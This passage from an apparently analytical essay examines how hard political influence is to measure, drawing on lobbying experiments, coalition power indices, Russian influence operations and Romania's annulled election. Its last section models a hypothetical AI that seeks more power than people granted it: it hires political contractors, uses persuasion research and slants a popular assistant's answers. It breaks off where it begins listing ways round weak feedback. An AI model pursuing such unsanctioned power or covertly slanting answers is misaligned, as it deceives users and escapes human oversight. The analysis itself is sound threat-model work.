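The standard error in the last row is zero because nobody in either group tweeted, which left no variation to measure. The estimate is still uncertain, because with 96 legislators contacted, the true rate of tweeting could have been as high as about 3%. Averaging the other three estimates, weighted by precision, gives an effect of −1.2 points with a standard error of about 1, which makes a gain of more than a point unlikely.

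Camp and colleagues conclude that the information worked when it came from the staff member, but the evidence for this is weak. Legislators whom the staff member was assigned to brief were about 10 points more likely to cosponsor a bill than those in the control group. Much of that gap arose because two popular bills happened to come up more often in the staff member's briefings. Adjusting for this reduced the estimate to 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1, which is not clearly different from zero.

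The experiments also left out some of the most important people. The college lobbyist insisted on contacting party leaders, so they could not be randomly assigned, and the last experiment excluded legislative leaders and some committee leaders. The lobbying came late, when the bills were largely written. A lobbyist who got one sentence into a draft a year earlier might have had far more influence without changing anyone's public position.

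Other experiments suggest that it matters who does the lobbying and where. Camp and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, though calls from constituents may have. In another, by Grose and colleagues, lobbying legislators' staff raised public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staff to dinner.

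Bergan's 2009 experiment on grassroots lobbying, in which ordinary citizens contact politicians, is unusual because it measured actual votes. Advocates emailed New Hampshire legislators about a smoking bill and left a random group off the list. Bergan found that the emails increased support for the bill. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) cites the study as evidence that lobbying changes politicians' behaviour, though the experiment covered only one bill in one state.

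### Forty-nine seats, forty-eight and three

Dividing the credit is even harder when a result needs several partners. Suppose three parties have 49, 48 and 3 seats in a parliament, and a government needs 51. Any two of them can form a government, but none can do so alone.

Power indices measure how often a party's seats turn a losing coalition into a winning one. The Banzhaf index counts, for every winning coalition, the parties whose departure would make it lose. When there are three parties and any two form a majority, both members of each two-party coalition are essential, and no party is essential when all three join. Each party accounts for two of the six times a party is essential, so it scores one-third. The Shapley–Shubik index adds the parties one at a time in every possible order and counts how often each one completes a majority. The second party to join always does, and each party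 comes second in two of the six orders, so each again scores one-third.

By this measure, the party with three seats is as powerful as the one with 49. If those two form a government, the adviser who persuaded the small party and the adviser who persuaded the large one can each claim all the credit. As with the causes of a narrow election win, both claims can be true, because the government needed both parties. But the claims can't be treated as shares of the credit, since they would add up to 200%.

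The advisers' effect on policy depends on what would have happened instead. If the small party had refused, the party with 49 seats might have joined the party with 48 and passed the same laws. In that case the small party's adviser affected which parties governed but not which laws passed.

Standard indices leave out such alternatives because they are based only on the number of seats. They treat every coalition as equally possible, although parties may hate each other or have made promises to voters. If the two large parties would never govern together without the small one, every majority needs the small party, which then has two-thirds of the power under the Shapley–Shubik index and 60% under the Banzhaf index. The indices also leave out bargaining skill and how much each party cares about a particular law.

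Voting power scores show why an election campaign's effect on seats can be a poor guide to its effect on power. Moving one seat from the smallest party to the second-largest can leave every party's score unchanged. Moving two seats from the second-largest party to the largest can give the largest a majority, and with it all the power.

Coalitions of interest groups cause a similar problem, because every group on the same side gets the same result. Baumgartner and colleagues describe a dispute over whether to let companies make generic AIDS drugs for Africa without paying the original manufacturers. ACT UP, a protest group with no lobbyists or paid staff, supported the idea, and the drug industry's powerful trade association opposed it. Congress dropped the proposal, but President Clinton put it into effect by executive order.

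ACT UP could count this as a victory over a much richer opponent. But many other groups and several government officials were on its side, and an evaluator can't tell from the outcome what each contributed. To judge ACT UP's effect, the evaluator would need to know what Clinton would have done without its protests.

### Money that stays in the bank

Some campaigns work by threatening people, and a successful threat may leave nothing to measure. Kalla and Broockman compare researchers who study only the political money that gets spent to police who conclude that guns don't matter in robberies because robbers rarely fire them.

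Suppose 40 legislators plan to sponsor a bill that would regulate an industry. The industry puts $100 million into a campaign fund and announces that it will oppose anyone who sponsors the bill. Thirty-seven legislators drop the idea. The other three go ahead because their seats are safe, and the fund spends $3 million against them and loses every race. Its public record is three losses in three races, but it has deterred 37 of the 40 planned sponsors. If the last three had also given in, the fund would have spent nothing and would have no public record.

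The record would also be blank if nobody had planned to sponsor the bill. Dür gives a real example of this problem. The European Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react before it proposes changes to agricultural policy, so a lack of visible lobbying doesn't mean farmers lack influence.

The CREDO experiment provides some evidence that money can have an effect before anyone gives it. The email didn't offer a donation or name the candidates the visitors had supported, yet it got them meetings with more senior people. Kalla and Broockman suggest that offices may have hoped for a donation or wanted to stop one from going to an opponent. The experiment can't show which motive was at work, and it tested a mild hint from ordinary donors, not a threat from a rich industry.

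Evaluators can look for indirect signs of deterrence. If politicians running again stop talking about a subject after a fund appears, while retiring politicians keep talking about it, fear of the fund is a plausible explanation. Comparing what the same politicians say about other subjects would help rule out a general change in mood. But retiring politicians may differ in other ways, such as wanting jobs in the industry. Asking politicians directly is unlikely to settle the question, since few will admit they gave in.

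Groups can also easily claim deterrence after losing a race. Supporters of the AI and crypto industries' super PACs can claim success even when a candidate they opposed wins, by saying the spending frightened that candidate's colleagues. An evaluator should give such claims little weight unless the group recorded in advance which politicians it expected to go quiet, and on which bills.

### Judging the advocate

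Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argue in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011) that foundations should judge the organisations they fund more than the results of particular campaigns. Good work often fails because the political moment is wrong, and a tactic that succeeds once may fail the next time because opponents have learned to counter it. They therefore recommend using informed judgement, which they think no formula can replace, to assess an organisation's longer record, its reputation among people who know the field and its ability to adapt.

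A single result is weak evidence of an organisation's skill at advocacy, and even a longer record is less informative than it seems. Policy changed on about 40% of the issues Baumgartner and colleagues studied. Suppose 100 organisations each campaign for change on five issues, with a 40% chance of success on each whatever they do. About nine of them will win on at least four issues and look like excellent advocates.

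Suppose instead that one organisation raises the chance of success from 40% to 50%. Even an evaluator who knew the 40% figure exactly would need to observe about 190 of its campaigns to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the organisation ran ten four-year campaigns at a time, that would take 76 years.

Like super PACs' win rates, these records depend on which fights an organisation chooses. One that only defends existing laws will usually win more often than one that tries to change them. An estimate of each campaign's chances at the start therefore has to account for whether it was defending or trying to change the law, who opposed it, and what the White House wanted.

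Adaptability is hard to judge fairly once the result is known, because the same change of plan can look like skill if the organisation wins and a lack of direction if it loses. To test whether adaptability predicts success, funders could have experts rate organisations' adaptability in advance, then check whether the highly rated ones did better than expected. Political professionals have been poor at predicting the results of message tests, which is a reason for caution about such ratings, though judging organisations is a different task and experts may be better at it.

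Teles and Schmitt's approach is more useful for deciding whom to fund next than for proving what past funding achieved. A funder can check fairly quickly whether an organisation knows which officials matter and whether it changes course when a key ally drops out. The funder could also ask the organisation to write down who it expects to support a bill, how sure it is, and what would make it change its plan. The funder could check some of those forecasts within months, long before anyone knew whether the bill would pass.

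## Judging covert operations and the contractors who run them

A foundation can ask an advocacy group to write down its forecasts and check them later. Covert influence operations are harder to judge because the sponsor hides its role and often works through contractors. Outsiders who discover an operation can see its posts and how far they spread, but they may not know what it was meant to achieve. The sponsor knows the goal but relies on the contractor to report the results. Neither the outsiders nor the sponsor can usually see how many people changed their minds.

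### How far a message spreads

In *The Breakout Scale* (2020), Nimmo, then head of investigations at the social media analytics company Graphika, sorts operations by where their messages have spread. This gives investigators a quick way to compare them while they are still running.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | A Polish network that sent 15,000 tweets in minutes and faded within hours |
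| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching new communities | A pro-Chinese spam network whose only reactions came from its own accounts |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Tweets from fake Russian accounts in a *Los Angeles Times* article |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians repeat the message | Donald Trump repeating a claim about Google that a Russian outlet had spread |
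| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The leak of hacked Democratic Party emails in 2016, after which the party's chair resigned |

A message can't persuade people it never reaches, directly or through others. A low category is therefore fairly good evidence that an operation has had little effect so far, but a high one doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind. Nimmo accepts this and calls the scale a measure of potential impact, because investigators can't practically measure changes in opinion during a live operation.

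An operation can be in a high category and still have a small effect, as two rallies in Houston show. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation whose Facebook adverts Silva and colleagues studied, secretly called for opposing protests over an Islamic centre on the same day. In one invitation it encouraged people to bring guns, which put the operation in Category Six. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo at first considered the operation a success but later questioned that judgement, because outsiders don't know whether the organisers wanted a crowd or a fight. The top category is a reasonable warning before such a rally, when people might get shot, but it describes the outcome poorly.

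EU DisinfoLab, a disinformation research organisation, compared six frameworks for assessing impact. It found that only the Breakout Scale and its own Impact-Risk Index, which scores individual hoaxes, give clear instructions for measuring impact. All six involve some speculation, and most do not clearly distinguish potential impact, which investigators infer from views and shares, from actual changes in attitudes or behaviour.

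### Russian tweets in 2016

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues looked for such changes in people who might have seen an operation's posts. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times between April 2016 and the presidential election, and asked them afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and used a list Twitter had published to identify the posts that came from Russian accounts.

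About 63% of users could have seen at least one Russian post, which suggests a total of 32 million Americans, but 1% of the respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures. In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of about four Russian posts a day and a median of zero, compared with averages of 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the operation mostly reached people who probably favoured Trump already.

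Eady and colleagues then compared each person's vote with the candidate they had preferred in April. Exposure to the Russian accounts was associated with a change of −0.18 percentage points in voting for Trump, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

Hillary Clinton lost Wisconsin, one of several close states she needed to win, by 0.77 points, so about 0.39% of the state's voters would have had to switch sides to reverse the result. The top of the interval is twice that, but it applies only to Twitter users, who made up about 21% of American adults. If Wisconsin was typical and the posts affected only Twitter users, that corresponds to about 0.16% of all voters, less than half of what Clinton needed.

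That calculation is reassuring only if the comparison is fair, and exposure to the Russian posts wasn't randomly assigned. Comparing people with their own earlier answers removes the influence of stable traits, but other events during the campaign could have affected heavily exposed people differently from everyone else. Trump's existing supporters also couldn't move any further towards him on this measure, though that problem is less worrying because the researchers got equivalent results after adjusting for people's first preference.

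The study found no sign of persuasion on policy issues either, although it could have missed a moderate effect. It ruled out relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of its 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation, and most of the estimates were much closer to zero. For comparison, the most informative AI conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment moved support for a petition by about 0.2 standard deviations.

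Eady and colleagues measured which posts appeared in people's feeds, so they don't know which ones people read. They also could not study other platforms, the hacked emails that Nimmo puts in Category Six, or the effect of the long public argument about Russian interference. They suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked.

### The Social Design Agency's own account

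Two leaks from the Social Design Agency (SDA) gave outsiders a rare look at how a covert contractor describes its work to its sponsor. The SDA is a Russian public relations firm that works for the Russian presidential administration. It is one of the organisations behind Doppelganger, a campaign launched in 2022 that used fake copies of news websites to weaken support for Ukraine.

Laine and Morozova (2024), in *Leaked Files from Putin’s Troll Factory*, describe the targets in the first leak. A project in Germany would count as a success if the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) reached 20% in the polls. Another target was for 55% of Germans to be unwilling to sacrifice their well-being for victory. In France the targets were 20% for the far-right National Rally and more than 44% on a similar question about sacrifice.

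These targets measure levels of support, not the SDA's effect on them. The AfD could reach 20% because of immigration or the economy, without any help from Russia. Polls are also too imprecise to reveal a small contribution. If the party's true support is 20%, a poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it could not detect an extra tenth of a point from the SDA's work.

After the European Parliament elections of June 2024, the SDA noted that right-wing parties had gained seats and called its social media campaign a "serious success". In the same document, it admitted that far-right gains might not help Russia, citing Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, who supports Ukraine, and the National Rally's Marine Le Pen, who had applauded President Zelensky during his visit to Paris. Even if the SDA had won votes for these parties, its sponsor might have gained little.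 The SDA argued instead that the world saw the results as a success for Russian propaganda.

The SDA also claimed to have produced 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. Its records list eight commentators and one "bot farm operator", so if the figure is real, bots must have posted nearly all the comments. It claimed another 39,899 items, including 4,641 videos and 2,516 memes and graphics.

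The files also contain more specific claims of credit. According to a Radio Free Europe article republished by FinChannel, the SDA claimed in its records that it created a meme mocking Zelensky that Elon Musk shared on X and other users reshared 86,000 times. If so, the meme reached a real audience. But without it, Musk might have posted a similar joke from somebody else that day, and 86,000 reshares don't show that anyone thought less of Zelensky afterwards.

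A second leak, in 2026, contains larger numbers. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes an internal report on a fake news video from June 2025 claiming that Zelensky had bought his mother a luxury flat. The report estimated that the story could have reached 86 million views worldwide, and attributed more than 10 million views to 19 "project contractors" who had shared it abroad. Two of the posts still online have about 2 million and 1.5 million views.

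Nobody has independently verified the two larger figures. The 10 million may be a fair count of what the contractors' posts received, while the 86 million is an estimate of how far the story could have spread. The SDA wrote the report within days of the video appearing, too early to know whether any change in opinion would last.

Researchers who have studied the files are sceptical of the SDA's influence. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), a Lund University study of more than 3,000 leaked documents, concludes that people overestimated the campaign's impact. Thomas Rid of Johns Hopkins University also examined the files and wrote about them in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "The Lies Russia Tells Itself", which he discusses in a Lawfare interview (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024).

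### Paying for what can be counted

An agency's reports can become misleading even if the agency never lies. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain how rewarding only the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expect this to make teachers spend more time on the basic skills that are tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking.

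In a simple version of their model, an agency divides its time between persuading people, which the sponsor can't see, and producing things it can report, such as comments:

**agency's gain = fixed fee + bonus × hours of reportable work − cost of total hours**

An hour of work costs the agency the same on either task. With any bonus at all, the agency can raise its pay at no extra cost by moving an hour from persuasion to reportable work, so it stops persuading people altogether. Without a bonus, it has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide its time as the sponsor asks.

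Suppose an agency will work 100 hours for a fixed fee, and the sponsor asks it to spend 80 on persuasion and 20 on posting comments. An hour of persuasion wins two supporters. An hour of posting produces 1,000 comments, which together win an average of 0.1 supporters. The sponsor then adds a bonus for each comment, and the agency decides to work 120 hours.

| | Fixed fee | Fee plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
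| Hours of persuasion | 80 | 0 |
| Hours of posting | 20 | 120 |
| Comments reported | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| Supporters won | 162 | 12 |

Every number in the agency's report is true, but the sponsor sees six times as many comments and pays more for them while the number of supporters won falls by 93%.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed fee is better than a bonus of this kind when the unmeasured task is essential. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for time. This depends on their assumption that people will do some work without a bonus, because they don't mind working up to a point.

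That assumption may be too generous for a propaganda contractor. An agency that doesn't care about the result might do very little for a fixed fee. If it wants its contract renewed, it has to show results, so the prospect of renewal works like a bonus. It could even buy fake reactions cheaply.

The leaks partly fit the model. One SDA project aimed at Germany and France had quotas of 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments on articles. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes in detail the second leak, which contains chats between SDA staff and Sofia Zakharova, an official in the presidential administration. Zakharova demanded to know why the SDA had kept notes of closed meetings. Another user told her that the agency's head, Ilya Gambashidze, had been in the office less often. The Kremlin could therefore watch its contractor closely,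 but this kind of monitoring would not show whether Germans had changed their minds.

Officials may not always want a more accurate measure. Zakharova seems to have needed approval from a more senior official, Sergei Kiriyenko, and a finding that the SDA had achieved nothing might have embarrassed everyone who had supported its work. The 19 contractors who spread the story about the flat probably had similar reasons to make their results look good. Each extra intermediary has another chance to leave out bad news.

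In its plans for 2026, the SDA also measures progress by output. The plans include an AI-driven reference site for Germany, which Laine and colleagues report already had more than 200,000 pages. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reports that the SDA wants such sites to shape how both AI chatbots and people understand politics. The page count doesn't show whether chatbots use the pages or whether people believe the chatbots' answers.

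### "Deutsche Welle is writing about us"

An agency can use hostile press coverage to convince its sponsor that a campaign worked. The sponsor may doubt a count of 33.9 million comments, but it can read a foreign newspaper for itself. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) found that the SDA tracked press coverage and reports by researchers and Meta to judge its own effectiveness. Such reports look like independent confirmation because the people who write them have no wish to help the agency.

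Exposure confirms that an operation exists, but it is weak evidence that the operation works. Suppose an operation is equally likely to be effective or ineffective, and that investigators expose 80% of effective operations and 70% of ineffective ones. By Bayes' rule, exposure raises the probability that the operation is effective from 50% to only about 53%. If clumsy operations are easier to catch, exposure should lower that probability.

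Investigators can also make an operation look more important than it is, and Nimmo warns that they may do this by comparing its reach with that of an unsuitable news outlet. Even hostile coverage can raise an operation's category on the Breakout Scale, because it introduces the message to new people. This is reasonable for a measure of spread, but readers could easily mistake the higher category for evidence of persuasion.

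Pamment and Tsurtsumia find that countermeasures against Doppelganger did not have the intended effects, and that the SDA used them to strengthen its position. Exposing the campaign may still have been the right decision, because the SDA might have reached many more people without sanctions and account removals, and nobody can observe that alternative. Evaluating a countermeasure, like evaluating a campaign, requires estimating what would have happened without it. EU DisinfoLab lists the lack of such evaluations as a major gap.

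The SDA and its overseers also counted news coverage as success when the operations involved vandalism. In September 2025 a group left pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. A court in Serbia later convicted three men and found that Russian intelligence had directed them. An internal report on the operation ended with a long list of news articles. In Germany, vandals filled the exhaust pipes of hundreds of cars with foam and tried to make the Green Party look responsible. Afterwards, one user wrote to Zakharova that the broadcaster Deutsche Welle was "writing about us".

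Coverage may be part of the goal in such cases. According to one leaked message, taking part in influence campaigns around the world strengthens Russia's image as a global power. If the Kremlin wants to look powerful, articles about its reach could be more than a proxy for success, but they still wouldn't show how readers' opinion of Russia had changed. The Serbian court found that the vandals aimed to stir up hatred between Jews and Muslims and destabilise France and Germany, and a list of articles doesn't show whether they succeeded.

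Rewarding an agency for coverage gives it a reason to choose shocking stunts over quieter work. Pamment, commenting on the second leak, sees "a pattern of reckless escalation". Incentives may partly explain this, but the interest in street action was not new, since a planning document from May 2023 had already proposed organising mass protests in NATO countries. The attacks harmed the communities they targeted, whether or not they had a wider political effect.

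### Romania's annulled election

A Romanian court cancelled a presidential election because of an alleged covert campaign, whose effect on the vote is still unknown. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, had 1% support in a poll three weeks before the first round, according to *A reuşit "Regele TikTokului" din România să influenţeze alegerile prezidenţiale din 2024*, Observator News' summary of a Bloomberg investigation. On 24 November 2024 he came first of 13 candidates with 22.9% of the vote.

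Romania's president then declassified intelligence about thousands of social media accounts that had promoted Georgescu. The documents attributed the activity to a "state actor", which Germany and the United States later said was Russia. TRT World's *Romania's top court annuls presidential vote won by independent candidate* reports that the Kremlin had already denied interfering. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the first round, citing non-transparent use of digital technology and AI, and undeclared campaign funding. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, held in May 2025.

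The court based its decision on breaches of the rules, which can happen without changing the result, so the decision is not evidence of how many votes the campaign won. Proof that Russia ran the accounts would also not show that they persuaded anyone.

A French government report found that videos with Georgescu's hashtag received 73.2 million views on TikTok in seven days. Romania has about 9 million TikTok users, so this averages just over one view per user per day. Some of the views may have come from fake accounts or from abroad, and some of the videos may have criticised him.

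Georgescu's rise from 1% to 22.9% is also only a before-and-after comparison. The poll may have missed some of his supporters, and others may have decided late for reasons unrelated to TikTok. Online videos could still matter more in such a race than in an American presidential election, because there were many candidates and Georgescu had no party label. American primaries are similar, but even the upper end of Kalla and Broockman's interval for primaries, about 10 points, would explain less than half of his rise. However, those experiments didn't test anything like weeks of constant videos.

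Prosecutors have called the role of Bogdan Peschir, a cryptocurrency trader, "decisive". Authorities say he spent nearly $1 million on TikTok in support of Georgescu's campaign, including gifts to people who promoted the candidate. Peschir says he enjoyed giving his own money to TikTok creators and also happened to support Georgescu. Police arrested him in March 2025, but prosecutors had not indicted him when Bloomberg wrote about the case. The amount he spent doesn't show how many votes it won.

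A rival party may have paid for some of the content that helped Georgescu. *Doi ani de la alegerile anulate* (Neag, 2026) reports on an investigation into money that the National Liberal Party spent to promote its own candidate, Nicolae Ciucă, but that ended up funding a campaign for Georgescu. Representatives of the company Kensington Communication complained to prosecutors in 2024, and the case was still open in December 2026. If the reports are right, a contractor could have truthfully told the Liberals that it had delivered their videos and that people had watched them, even though the videos helped an opponent. Romanian party money might also have paid for some of the online support that officials attributed to a foreign state.

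Two years after the annulment, there is still no official report on it (Digi24, *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport*, 2026). The criminal cases against Georgescu are moving forward but are unlikely to show what the online campaign achieved. In August 2026 the High Court allowed the trial of Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others for alleged actions against the constitutional order (Dumitrescu, *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*, 2026). In a separate case, prosecutors accuse Georgescu of promoting fascist ideas (Marica, *Romania’s former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu released from judicial supervision*).

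Critics of the annulment point to weaknesses in the official account. *Romania, si sgretolano le accuse dietro l’annullamento delle elezioni*, an article in the partisan Italian newspaper La Verità, reports that an appeal court excluded much of the evidence against Georgescu because prosecutors had obtained it illegally. It also cites a US congressional committee report that disputes Russian interference. The court's ruling concerned the criminal case, so it doesn't show that the online campaign was genuine or that it had no effect.

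The operation belongs in Category Six of the Breakout Scale because it triggered a policy response, whether or not it won any votes. If its sponsor wanted Romanians to lose trust in elections, the annulment may have served that aim more than the videos did. Digi24 quotes a political analyst who speaks of a "collective trauma".

TikTok's records could show how many of the accounts were fake and where in Romania people watched the videos. An evaluator could then check whether Georgescu did better where people watched more of the videos. But his supporters would probably have watched more of them anyway, so even these records would leave the confounding problem that Eady and colleagues faced.

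## What weak feedback means for an AI that works through others

An AI that hired political contractors would have the same problem as the Russian officials who oversaw the Social Design Agency. It could watch the contractors work without knowing whether they had changed anyone's mind. Suppose an AI seeks more power than people have agreed to give it. It is excellent at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer in seconds, but it has poor political judgement, so it pays consultants, organisers or other AI systems to win elections and build alliances. If it can't tell good political work from bad, it may waste most of its money. Whether that would protect anyone depends on which parts of politics the AI could check, and on whether it would need to check them.

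### Hiring an expert without being one

In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that money can't buy expertise if the buyer can't recognise it. Some people probably know which orders would efficiently raise a country's GDP, but a president can't tell them apart from the millions who wrongly think they know. Wentworth makes the same point about Jeff Bezos, who could perhaps cure cancer with a billion dollars but doesn't know whom to pay.

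Being very intelligent would help the AI less than one might expect. Suppose 100 consultants apply to work for it. Five of them raise a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, and the other 95 have no effect. Each has worked on ten races. On average, about five of the ordinary consultants and one of the skilled ones will have won at least eight. Hiring someone with such a record raises the chance of getting a skilled consultant from 5% to about 14%. The AI could be far better at statistics than any human client and still choose no better from these win records, because they contain no more information about who is skilled.

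Asking the applicants for forecasts would produce more data, since a consultant can make hundreds a year, but predicting how a parliament will vote is a different skill from changing the vote.

After hiring someone, the AI could check some of the work quickly and some of it hardly at all.

| Task | What the AI could check | How soon | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a message | Wording, facts, effect on survey answers | Hours or days | Effect on votes months later |
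| Talking to the public | Replies, and small actions such as signing a petition | Minutes or weeks | Whether people act again when it costs them more |
| Lobbying an official | Meetings, public statements, votes | Weeks or years | What the official would have done anyway |
| Building an alliance | Promises and small favours | Weeks or months | Whether allies stay loyal in a crisis |
| Winning a national election | The result | Once | How much the campaign contributed |

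Loyalty is especially hard to check because a disloyal ally has good reason to behave well until a crisis. Suppose half of the AI's allies are loyal and always do small favours when asked, while the other half would desert it in a crisis but still do small favours 95% of the time. After an ally has done ten favours in a row, the probability that it is loyal rises from 50% to only 63%. Asking for a greater sacrifice would be more informative, but it could drive the ally away.

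### Better than champion debaters

The AI might not need to hire anyone to persuade people. In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* published large experiments on how conversations with AI change political opinions. In the *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The leading models moved people's agreement with a policy by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

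Candidates were harder for AI chatbots to promote than policies. In the *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024 (summarised in Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and around a third of the effect remained a month later. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the effects were above 10 points. This fits the field experiments in which canvassing also moved votes more when people couldn't rely on a party label.

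In newer experiments, described in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Letting them practise against the AI narrowed the gap only slightly, but limiting the AI to human typing speed and message length removed it. Without that limit, the AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54.

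The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how many claims it can make in a short time. That helps in a conversation, but it isn't political judgement. An AI that debated better than anyone could still choose the wrong allies or start a conflict at the wrong time.

The *Science* study also shows that quick feedback can make an AI more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and their coauthors used about 56,000 conversations to train a model that predicted how much each reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, and a model small enough to run on a laptop became as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. The leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. In the open models, the method also lowered the share of accurate claims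 by 2.2 points, although nobody had instructed them to be less accurate.

The feedback in that study came from opinions people gave straight after talking, and most of the effect on opinion fades. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months after the test of debaters and canvassers, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. An AI that chose its arguments by their immediate effect could therefore get better at changing opinions without learning much about what changes votes months later.

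### One in a hundred replies

The researchers paid people to take part in all of these experiments. A real campaign has to find people willing to talk about politics with a chatbot, and few are. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) included the cost of finding these people when it compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning.

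In two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign adverts. In the first, both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The effect was about 13 percentage points at first and 5 points about a month later. The researchers then tried to recruit people for conversations outside the experiment.

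| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| Adverts on Meta's platforms, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column divides the cost of a conversation by 0.05, the lasting effect. Chatbots look cheaper than conventional campaigning, which Chen and colleagues put at $100 per person persuaded, but the two figures rest on different assumptions. They asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive outside a survey, where people can ignore it. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer for the video but assumed the chatbots would keep their whole effect.

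They chose these assumptions deliberately, to avoid underestimating the chatbots. With adverts at $50 per thousand views, as they assumed, the cost per person persuaded works out as follows:

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video advert | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for the video, 100% for the chatbot | $100 | $48–$74 |
| 14% for the video, 100% for the chatbot | $7 | $48–$74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $340–$530 |

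If the video kept more than about 2% of its effect, it would be cheaper than any of the three kinds of chatbot recruitment. The 1% assumption isn't absurd, since Kalla and Broockman's field experiments found almost no effect of late campaign contact in general elections. People who choose to talk to a chatbot may also pay more attention than people waiting for a YouTube video, so chatbots may lose less of their effect. But the experiment doesn't establish that chatbots persuade people more cheaply. It also measured opinions on policies, and changing those doesn't necessarily change how someone votes.

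The number of people willing to talk limits a campaign more than the price does:

**people persuaded = people reached × share who take part × effect on those who do**

Of 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1, only 73 (about 0.88%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If a campaign showed that advert to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, and the conversations had their full 5-point effect, it would persuade about 57,000 people. Averaged over everyone who saw the advert, that is 0.044 percentage points, slightly less than the 0.05 points that Chen and colleagues assumed for the video. The averages are close because fewer than one person in 100 takes part in the conversation, which in this calculation is 100 times as persuasive as the video.

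The campaign would also struggle to measure such a small average effect. By the sample size formula used earlier for the charity's letter, detecting an effect of 0.044 points on an evenly divided question takes about 20 million people per group. The campaign would need only about 1,600 per group if it instead compared people who had a political conversation with people who had a neutral one. This comparison would show whether the conversations worked, but not whether the campaign had reached enough people to matter.

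People also say they dislike being canvassed by a machine. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described different kinds of campaign contact to 3,600 people in Britain and the United States. People judged contact by an AI less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom than contact by a human, and thought worse of the organisation behind it. But they did not consistently say they were less willing to take part. Their answers were about imagined conversations, so they may not predict what people would do if a chatbot actually wrote to them.

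An AI that people already use would not have to recruit anyone. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so slanted answers in a popular assistant could reach far more people than any advert for a political chatbot. They would be easier to discover, though, because anyone can ask the assistant about politics and compare its answers. Discovery might weaken their effect, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people are harder to persuade when they think a model is biased.

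### Ways round weak feedback

For several reasons, an AI with poor political judgement might still be able to take power through politics, even if weak feedback kept it from learning from its mistakes.

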